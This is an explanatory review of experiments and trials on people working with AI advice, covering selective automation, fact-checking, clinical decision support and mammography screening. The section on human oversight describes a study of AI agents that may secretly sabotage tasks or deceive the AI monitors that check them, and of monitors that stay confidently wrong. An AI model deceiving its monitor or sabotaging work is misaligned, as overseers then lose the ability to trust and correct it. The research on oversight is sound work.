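Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session of 30 cases and no practice.

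| Experiments | Average *g* without feedback | Average *g* with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

These figures again compare the human working with AI to the human or the AI alone, whichever does better. The difference is clearer where the AI explained its answers, perhaps because feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. If so, that would also help account for the weak average effect of explanations. But only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback, and their average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to +0.48.

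None of the 74 papers randomly assigned some people to get feedback and others not to, so the experiments with feedback may also have had easier tasks or better-matched AI systems. The pattern held, though, when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time. In three studies with records of every case, they also found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had useful signals about its performance.

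If feedback does help, it will help some professions more than others. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. An experiment with immediate feedback may therefore overstate how well the recruiter could do, and one without feedback may understate how well the forecaster could do.

### Experiments with LLMs

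The 2024 meta-analysis stopped just as researchers began publishing experiments with chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI, mostly newer ones that the earlier analysis did not include. By late October 2026 their collection had 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Human with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
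| The human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals overlap, so there is no clear sign that people combine their judgement with generative AI better or worse than with older systems. The lower figure in the right-hand column depends partly on extreme results. Leaving out eight unusual experiments changes it to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero.

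Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the other 397 can test only augmentation. *AutoAnalysis* also covers far more than decisions, since it counts speed and creative quality as performance. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind the ones people use now.

AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. A separate agent, built on another company's model, checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the selection decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With no errors found in a sample of 30, up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked samples themselves, but describe this as a sanity check and call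 for larger independent audits.

There are far fewer studies to pool on clinicians using LLMs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies published by June 2025 and could combine only two of them on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the 95% interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to tell us much about whether LLMs help. With two studies, the usual method for pooling varied results multiplies the standard error by almost 13 to get a 95% interval, compared with about two when there are many studies.

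In two other studies, which measured broader scores for diagnosis and treatment, the average gain was 4.9 percentage points (0.7 to 9.1). Wang and colleagues also calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. It runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

Pools of medical imaging studies are larger, though they mostly concern specialised software. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combines 23 studies, in which clinicians found 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it. With AI, they also correctly cleared 87% of healthy patients, up from 82%, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

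In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, the AI alone found 89% of fractures, unaided readers found 83% and readers with AI found 88%. These figures come from different sets of studies, and only three studies tested readers with AI. If those three happened to include easier scans, the readers would have scored higher even if the AI had not helped them. The figures therefore only tentatively suggest augmentation without complementarity, meaning that readers do better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone.

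## Experiments comparing advice with dividing the cases

Most of the experiments so far gave every case to a person and varied whether she had advice. An organisation can also use *delegation*, giving some cases wholly to the AI and the rest wholly to people. Delegation can succeed even when advice fails. In the worked example of 100 questions, the AI alone scored 85 and the person with advice scored 84. Giving each type of question to the AI or the person, whichever was better at it, would have scored 89 without anyone having to judge advice.

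A study that tests only people alone, the AI alone and people with advice cannot show whether dividing the cases between people and the AI would work better than advice. Advice might pass the complementarity test and still be worse than a sensible division. One such division is *selective automation*, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, with or without its advice.

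### Which cases should the AI decide?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, work out which cases to automate from a single curve that an experiment can measure. Suppose an AI gives each case a calibrated probability *x* that the answer is yes. If the AI decides, it answers yes when *x* is above 50% and no when *x* is below 50%, so its chance of being right is

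max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. If the AI decides, its chance of being right is max(*x*, 1 − *x*), which is 90% when *x* is 90% and 80% when *x* is 20%. If a person decides after seeing *x*, her chance of being right is *V*(*x*). Researchers can measure *V* by showing people many cases with different values of *x*. The AI should decide wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

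In an example with invented values, an AI gives some statements a 90% chance of being true and others a 55% chance. People who see the 90% figure classify those statements correctly 82% of the time, because they sometimes wrongly override the AI. Letting the AI classify these statements alone would raise accuracy to 90%. The AI would be right about the other statements only 55% of the time, but people who see the figure and look the matter up are right 64% of the time, so people should decide those. If 60% of the statements are the first kind and 40% the second, overall accuracy is 76% for the AI alone, 74.8% for people with its advice, and 79.6% when the AI decides the first kind and people with advice decide the second.

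An ideal user would never score below the AI, because she could always copy its answer. If *V*(*x*) falls below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), people must be giving the AI's probability too little weight relative to their own judgement.

The method assumes that *V* stays the same whatever the organisation decides to automate or disclose. Someone who sees "70%" must do equally well whether the AI gave that exact case 70% or 70% is the average of a mixed group, half at 50% and half at 90%. If this holds, researchers can measure *V* once and use it to predict the results of untested policies.

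The assumption fails if people and the AI have much the same information. Suppose half the statements in a group are true, and the AI gives those 100% and the rest 0%, but people see only the group's average of 50%. People with the AI's information will judge them all correctly, but they would be guessing about a statement to which the AI itself gave 50%.

### A fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia articles were true. About 65% of the statements were. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o for each statement and earned more for accurate answers. They could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. They did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was lower or higher.

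The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024 they tested all five on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see about each statement | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
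| People decide everything | The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases | Only the average for the remaining cases, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases | The AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The two closest predictions were easier to make, because the AI decided about half the statements under those policies and the researchers already knew its accuracy on them. The largest error was for people without advice, who did better than predicted. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky think this is because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, which the assumption about *V* does not allow for. This error did not change which policies performed best.

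GPT-4o alone scored 73.3%. People with its advice on every statement scored about a point lower, so advice failed the complementarity test. Dividing the statements between people and the AI passed the test, scoring 1.6 points above the AI alone and six points above unassisted people. It also reduced the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds, when they decided everything with the AI's probability, to about 20 seconds, when the AI took the confident cases and each automated statement counted as zero seconds.

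Once the AI was deciding those cases, showing people its advice on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI was unsure about these remaining statements, so its advice contained little information. People also spent longer per statement on average when they had this advice.

To check whether the judgements could be combined in a better way, the researchers fitted a statistical formula to people's stated probabilities and the AI's. It scored 75.3%, barely more than the best division, so in this task sending each statement to the right party gave nearly all the available benefit.

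### Why people did worse than their adviser

The evidence suggests that people lost accuracy on confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much, rather than because they trusted the AI too little. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. The researchers estimate that perfect use of people's own information and the AI's would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. They estimate that correcting only people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their underuse of the AI's information would have raised it by 0.1.

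The radiologists who read X-rays with CheXpert, by contrast, gave the AI far too little weight but did not overrate their own readings. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is a guess based on two experiments with different tasks, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. If it is right, a course that builds trust in AI would do little for amateur fact-checkers. Feedback may not be enough either, since the fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and still overrated themselves.

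A designer could try to offset people's reluctance by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by displaying 100% whenever the true figure is at least 75%. The researchers calculate that people would score 74.7% if they took the exaggerated figures at face value, but 73.3% once they learned what the figures really meant, slightly less than with the true figures.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

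The same curve can be used to estimate the effect of a better AI. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 with access to web search, give probabilities for 5,000 statements. They then combined these probabilities with the *V* they had measured in 2024.

| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything with its advice | Best division | Share of cases for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
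| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division is barely better than full automation. People would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but mostly ones on which they and the AI are almost equally accurate. Having people decide every statement would now be more than three points less accurate than full automation.

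Nobody tested this with new participants, and people might respond differently to an adviser they know to be much better. Errors in the reference standard also matter more as the AI improves. The researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that proportion holds generally, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and differences of a fraction of a percentage point between policies mean little.

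The result also depends on the task. Fact-checkers can look up the same sources as a model with web search. People might keep a larger share of the cases in work where they have information the model lacks.

### Advice on the questions an AI finds hard

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried dividing a much more varied set of questions. The 1,886 questions cover general knowledge, expert science, long documents and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and the 420 people who answered without help were online workers, not experts.

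The researchers dropped one set of questions because the AI got almost all of them right. On the 952 test questions that remained, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for sending questions to people when the AI was unsure scored 69.3%. This was a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

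Even a perfect rule for dividing the questions could have added only about nine points, because people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Actual rules captured very little of that gain because the AI's stated confidence was a poor guide to which items those were.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether advice would make people more useful on the questions where the AI was least confident. New participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 such questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The 0.6-point lead over the AI is too small to show complementarity on so few questions. For the majority answer of three people, the benefit of the advice fell from about ten points to three.

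The gain came mainly from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance. But average accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got wrong, so the data are stronger evidence that advice failed to help people catch errors than that it caused new ones. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

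When the researchers divided all 952 questions and gave people this advice on the leftover cases, the best score was again 69.3%. As in the fact-checking experiment, the advice did not measurably raise the overall score.

In a second kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about the parts where it was unsure. This helped with questions about long texts and with some factual questions, but it produced no correct answers to the 17 hard deception questions. The AI's smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

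### What this means for human oversight of AI

Xu and colleagues included the deception questions because they are interested in *oversight* of AI, the monitoring and control of AI systems during training and use. Developers can have one AI monitor another, which is cheap and often more accurate than human checking. But the monitor may miss the same problems as the system it watches, or that system may deceive it. Human overseers are most useful when they catch what the monitor misses, and advice that helps them only when the monitor is right does not help them do this.

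Selective automation has a further problem on the three sets of deception questions, where the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. One set consisted of records of AI agents that might have been secretly carrying out sabotage. The AI judged these correctly only 59.4% of the time but remained confident. A developer who sent only the low-confidence records to human reviewers would miss many of the AI's mistakes. The developer could at least estimate how often the confident verdicts were wrong by having people check a random sample of them.

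People were better at spotting manipulation and signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. This gives some reason for optimism, because a developer who could predict the type of case in each record could send it to whichever was better at judging that type. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for signals inside the model that show when it is confidently wrong.

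The relevant comparison for oversight is therefore between an AI monitor alone and the same monitor with human reviewers, on the cases the monitor gets wrong. The experiment is only a first indication, since expert reviewers or stronger models might produce different results.

### The case for separate roles

Some medical researchers want to move away from having doctors and AI judge the same case together. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the CheXpert experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they think that merging the two efforts can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they propose:

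- **AI first:** the AI gathers background from the patient's records, and then a radiologist interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the scan, and then the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers case allocation the most promising of the three arrangements. It is also the only one that amounts to delegation. In the AI-first arrangement, the radiologist still depends on the AI. If the AI's summary omits an earlier cancer, that could mislead her as badly as a wrong diagnosis would, and nothing on the screen would prompt her to check.

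The fact-checking experiment supports case allocation, but its participants were amateurs and its errors harmed nobody. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in real clinics that measure accuracy, workload and what happens to patients. A pilot would need to compare the divided workflow with current practice and with a workflow in which radiologists see AI advice on every case. It would also have to follow up patients whose scans the AI cleared alone, because no radiologist would have had a chance to notice a disease the AI missed. Trials in breast screening have tested a related arrangement, using AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

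### The case for a human decider

Dividing the cases is not always acceptable, even if it would be more accurate, and one reason is accountability. Ferrario and colleagues write that research on complementarity usually studies settings where people remain accountable for the final decision, which excludes full automation. For example, a defendant can ask a judge to explain and defend a sentence, and a higher court can hold the judge to that explanation.

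Another reason is that some decisions depend on values. If judges disagree about how much mercy a defendant deserves, there may be no agreed right answer for calibrating the AI's probability, and then max(*x*, 1 − *x*) no longer measures how well automation would do. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about oversight, arguing that it takes human judgement to decide whether an AI's behaviour matches what people want, particularly in new situations where the AI cannot reliably tell what they want.

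If a person must decide every case, the relevant test is augmentation. Advice passed this test in the fact-checking experiment, where it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Showing just three levels of probability worked as well as showing the exact figure, so a simple display may be enough. Assisted people were 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best division of cases with GPT-4o, and an estimated 3.7 points less accurate with GPT-5.6 Sol. An organisation can decide that accountability is worth this loss, but it needs the comparison to know how large the loss is.

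The law may also require human involvement. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and law enforcement. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. People generally have a right to know when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

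These duties do not apply yet. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For high-risk AI covered by EU product legislation, the date is 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The amendment cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

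Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, which is different from requiring a person to decide each case, so by itself it does not seem to rule out selective automation, although other laws may. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, except where the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

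Giving someone the power to override an AI does not ensure that she will use that power well. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. To test whether oversight works, a regulator would need to compare the system alone with the system plus its overseer, on cases that include the system's errors. Comparing assisted people with unassisted ones would not test this, because the overseer's job is to improve on the system.

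The rule requiring two people needs its own test, which could compare one checker with two who work together and two who work apart. A second crew member made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulator, but those students worked side by side. People who check an identification separately may be less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

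## Randomised trials in clinics and screening programmes

Experiments on test cases can show whether advice improves a diagnosis, but only a trial with real patients can show whether it improves their health. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, hosted two large studies of the same AI tool in 2025. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in the first study, but their patients did not do measurably better in the second.

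The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the clinics' electronic record system. When a clinician finishes a section of her notes, GPT-4o checks what she has written and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice she can open or ignore, and red opens a warning she must acknowledge before continuing. The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow box led one clinician to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

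### Fewer errors in the notes

The first study is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool, and the study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. Then 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

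During the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The raters saw only the notes, so they could not tell an examination that never happened from one the clinician forgot to write down. This is a weakness because the tool also changed how clinicians wrote notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Two raters of the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error. Their agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it can't explain the gain, but a shared preference for fuller notes could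 explain part of it.

The result also depended on a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, before the campaign, the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and both could be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with others. Unresolved warnings fell to 20% of visits. In the control group, where the tool ran in the background but clinicians didn't see its warnings, the figure stayed at 40%. The 16% and 13% reductions are therefore effects of the tool and the campaign together. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

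Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients seek more care can also be a misleading measure of the care they received. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for more care (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

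### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a trial designed to measure effects on patients' health. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, died, or suffered another safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

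If the researchers had switched the tool on for a random half of each officer's patients, the trial would probably have understated its effect. An officer who has just learned to check one feverish infant's heart rate is likely to check the next infant's too, even with the tool off, so the patients without the tool would share its benefit. The first study suggests that clinicians do learn in this way. The share of visits in which the tool's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see its signals, and hardly changed among the others.

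Agweyu and colleagues therefore used *cluster randomisation*, which assigns whole groups of people together, in this case all the patients of one officer. The price is precision. A careful officer's patients will tend to do well and a careless officer's badly, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. Researchers multiply the number of patients they need by the *design effect*,

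1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patients per officer and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes of one officer's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a *ρ* of only about 0.006. Even such a slight similarity makes 4,700 patients worth about 3,100.

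### How an adjusted result can reverse the raw one

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the expert panel preferred the work of officers with the tool, who had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and for their treatment plan. But treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) compared with 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this estimate corresponds to about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

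This can happen when the two groups' patients come from different clinics. The table uses invented numbers for two clinics, one of which has much sicker patients.

| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) | 9 of 1,500 (0.6%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

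The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but total failures are higher with the tool because more of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic reveals the benefit because it compares patients within the same clinic.

The real trial had imbalances of this kind. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 trial patients at the Zimmerman clinic and officers without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. The first study had split the clinicians within each clinic, but the second seems to have randomised officers across the whole network. It was therefore sensible to adjust for clinic, as the researchers did in all their main analyses. The estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

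The result looks different depending on which figure is reported. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw rates, 2.2% and 2.0%.

### What the trial could have detected

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an outcome that falls from a share *p*₁ of patients to a share *p*₂, the number of patients needed in each group for 80% power is about

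7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. By this formula, that takes about 2,300 patients per group, or 3,500 after multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 to allow for clustering. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still be a large improvement for a clinic, but detecting it takes about 10,800 patients per group, or 16,200 with clustering. The trial had about 4,700 per group. If the tool prevented a quarter of treatment failures, the trial had only about one chance in three of finding a significant effect.

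Deaths and hospital admissions matter more to patients but are even rarer. They affected 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other. The researchers considered extending the trial to study these events, but calculations suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR the number was about 139,000.

### What officers did with urgent warnings

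The tool can help a patient only if the officer acts on its advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. The panel also judged whether each officer's response was justified.

| Officer's response to the alert | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 |
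| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 |

Officers fully followed fewer than one urgent alert in five. In the other 805 cases, the panel thought they had good reason not to follow the alert fully only 104 times. This looks like serious under-reliance, although the panel worked from records and may have missed some good reasons. In the first study, clinicians complained that the tool did not adequately consider which drugs were available locally.

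The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the first study's main results came after weeks of coaching. In the first study, clinicians with the tool also spent a median of 16 minutes on each visit, and those without it spent 13. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so officers may have spent little time responding to the warnings. They might also have had less to gain, because the trial began four days after the first study ended and some officers in the group without the tool may already have learned from it.

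### No benefit, or one too small to see?

The tool may have improved the records without improving care, and some of the trial's results support this reading. Among patients with a fever, officers made the right decision about antibiotics, including when to withhold them, for 42% with the tool and 46% without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if officers were making much better decisions, at least some of these measures would probably have improved.

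The other reading is that care did improve, but few patients' recovery depended on it. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many illnesses in primary care get better by themselves. The two studies together support this. Raters in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most of those errors evidently did no harm that showed within two weeks.

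A rough calculation shows how a trial could miss a real benefit. In the first study, the tool prevented about 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, reducing the rate from 2.0% to 1.7%. A trial would need almost 32,000 patients per group to detect that difference, even without clustering.

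The trial's estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A halving of treatment failure is therefore unlikely, and a modest benefit is somewhat more plausible than none. Even a modest benefit might be worthwhile for a clinic, because running the model cost four cents per patient, excluding installation and training. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

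### Showing that AI-supported screening is not much worse

Breast screening allows much larger trials. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but breast radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could save them time without missing more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading and followed them for two years.

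The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last round.

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A hospital might welcome that reduction even if the new method found no more cancers, as long as it was not much worse. A *non-inferiority* trial tests whether the new method meets that condition. The researchers decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, and the new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the methods lies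 on the acceptable side of that margin.

In MASAI the margin was 20%. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. To show that it was better, the upper end would have had to be below 1. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result by saying that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

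The Penda result was much like MASAI's. The upper end of its confidence interval for treatment failure was 1.08, so it would also have passed a non-inferiority test with a 20% margin if the researchers had planned one. People describe MASAI as a success and the Penda trial as a disappointment partly because the researchers set out to show different things. The different descriptions are reasonable, since the AI in MASAI saved radiologists a great deal of time and AI Consult saved clinical officers none.

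The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from finding additional cancers at screening rather than from missing fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and finding them early may help. Only longer follow-up can distinguish these from others that might never have caused harm, like many of the growths that AI finds in colonoscopy.

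The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report the difference without a formal test, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

### Triage and advice in the same trial

MASAI cannot show how much AI advice helped, because the AI both gave each mammogram a risk score, which decided whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas. A single radiologist read about 90% of the mammograms, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers and made up for the loss of a second reader. It is also possible that a single reader is enough for low-risk images, and that radiologists found more cancers because they knew which images to examine closely. The trial would give the same result in either case.

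Separating these explanations would take at least one more group, with AI triage but no marks. The Korean study AI-STREAM comes closer to isolating advice, because one radiologist read each mammogram with or without the AI, which only supported detection. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.01 without it, and the number of women they recalled did not change significantly. This suggests that the marks help, but the study was not randomised and the review gives no figures for interval cancers in it. The review calculates an average across MASAI, AI-STREAM and a third trial, in which AI replaced one of two readers, but advises against using that average because the trials addressed different questions.

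LungIMPACT, an English trial of chest X-rays, isolated the effect of triage. On randomly chosen days, the AI flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could read them first. On the other days, radiologists could still see the AI's output when they read an image, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry. The two groups therefore differed much more in when radiologists saw the X-rays than in what advice they had.

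AI flagging of chest X-rays reduced the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But patients did not get a cancer diagnosis or start treatment sooner, and their cancers were no less advanced. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) gives a median wait for a CT scan of 53 days in both groups. Getting the report 13 hours sooner makes little difference to a wait that long if patients still join the same queue for the scan.

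### When a better process reaches the patient

Trials in live care still often measure what clinicians do but not what happens to patients. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, found 11 studies, of which eight reported effects on clinicians and five on patients.

Some trials fail at an even earlier step, because clinicians hardly use the tool. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual. Practices with the stethoscopes did not diagnose more heart failure than the other practices (rate ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02). The practices with stethoscopes had about 700,000 registered patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with the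 device in a year.

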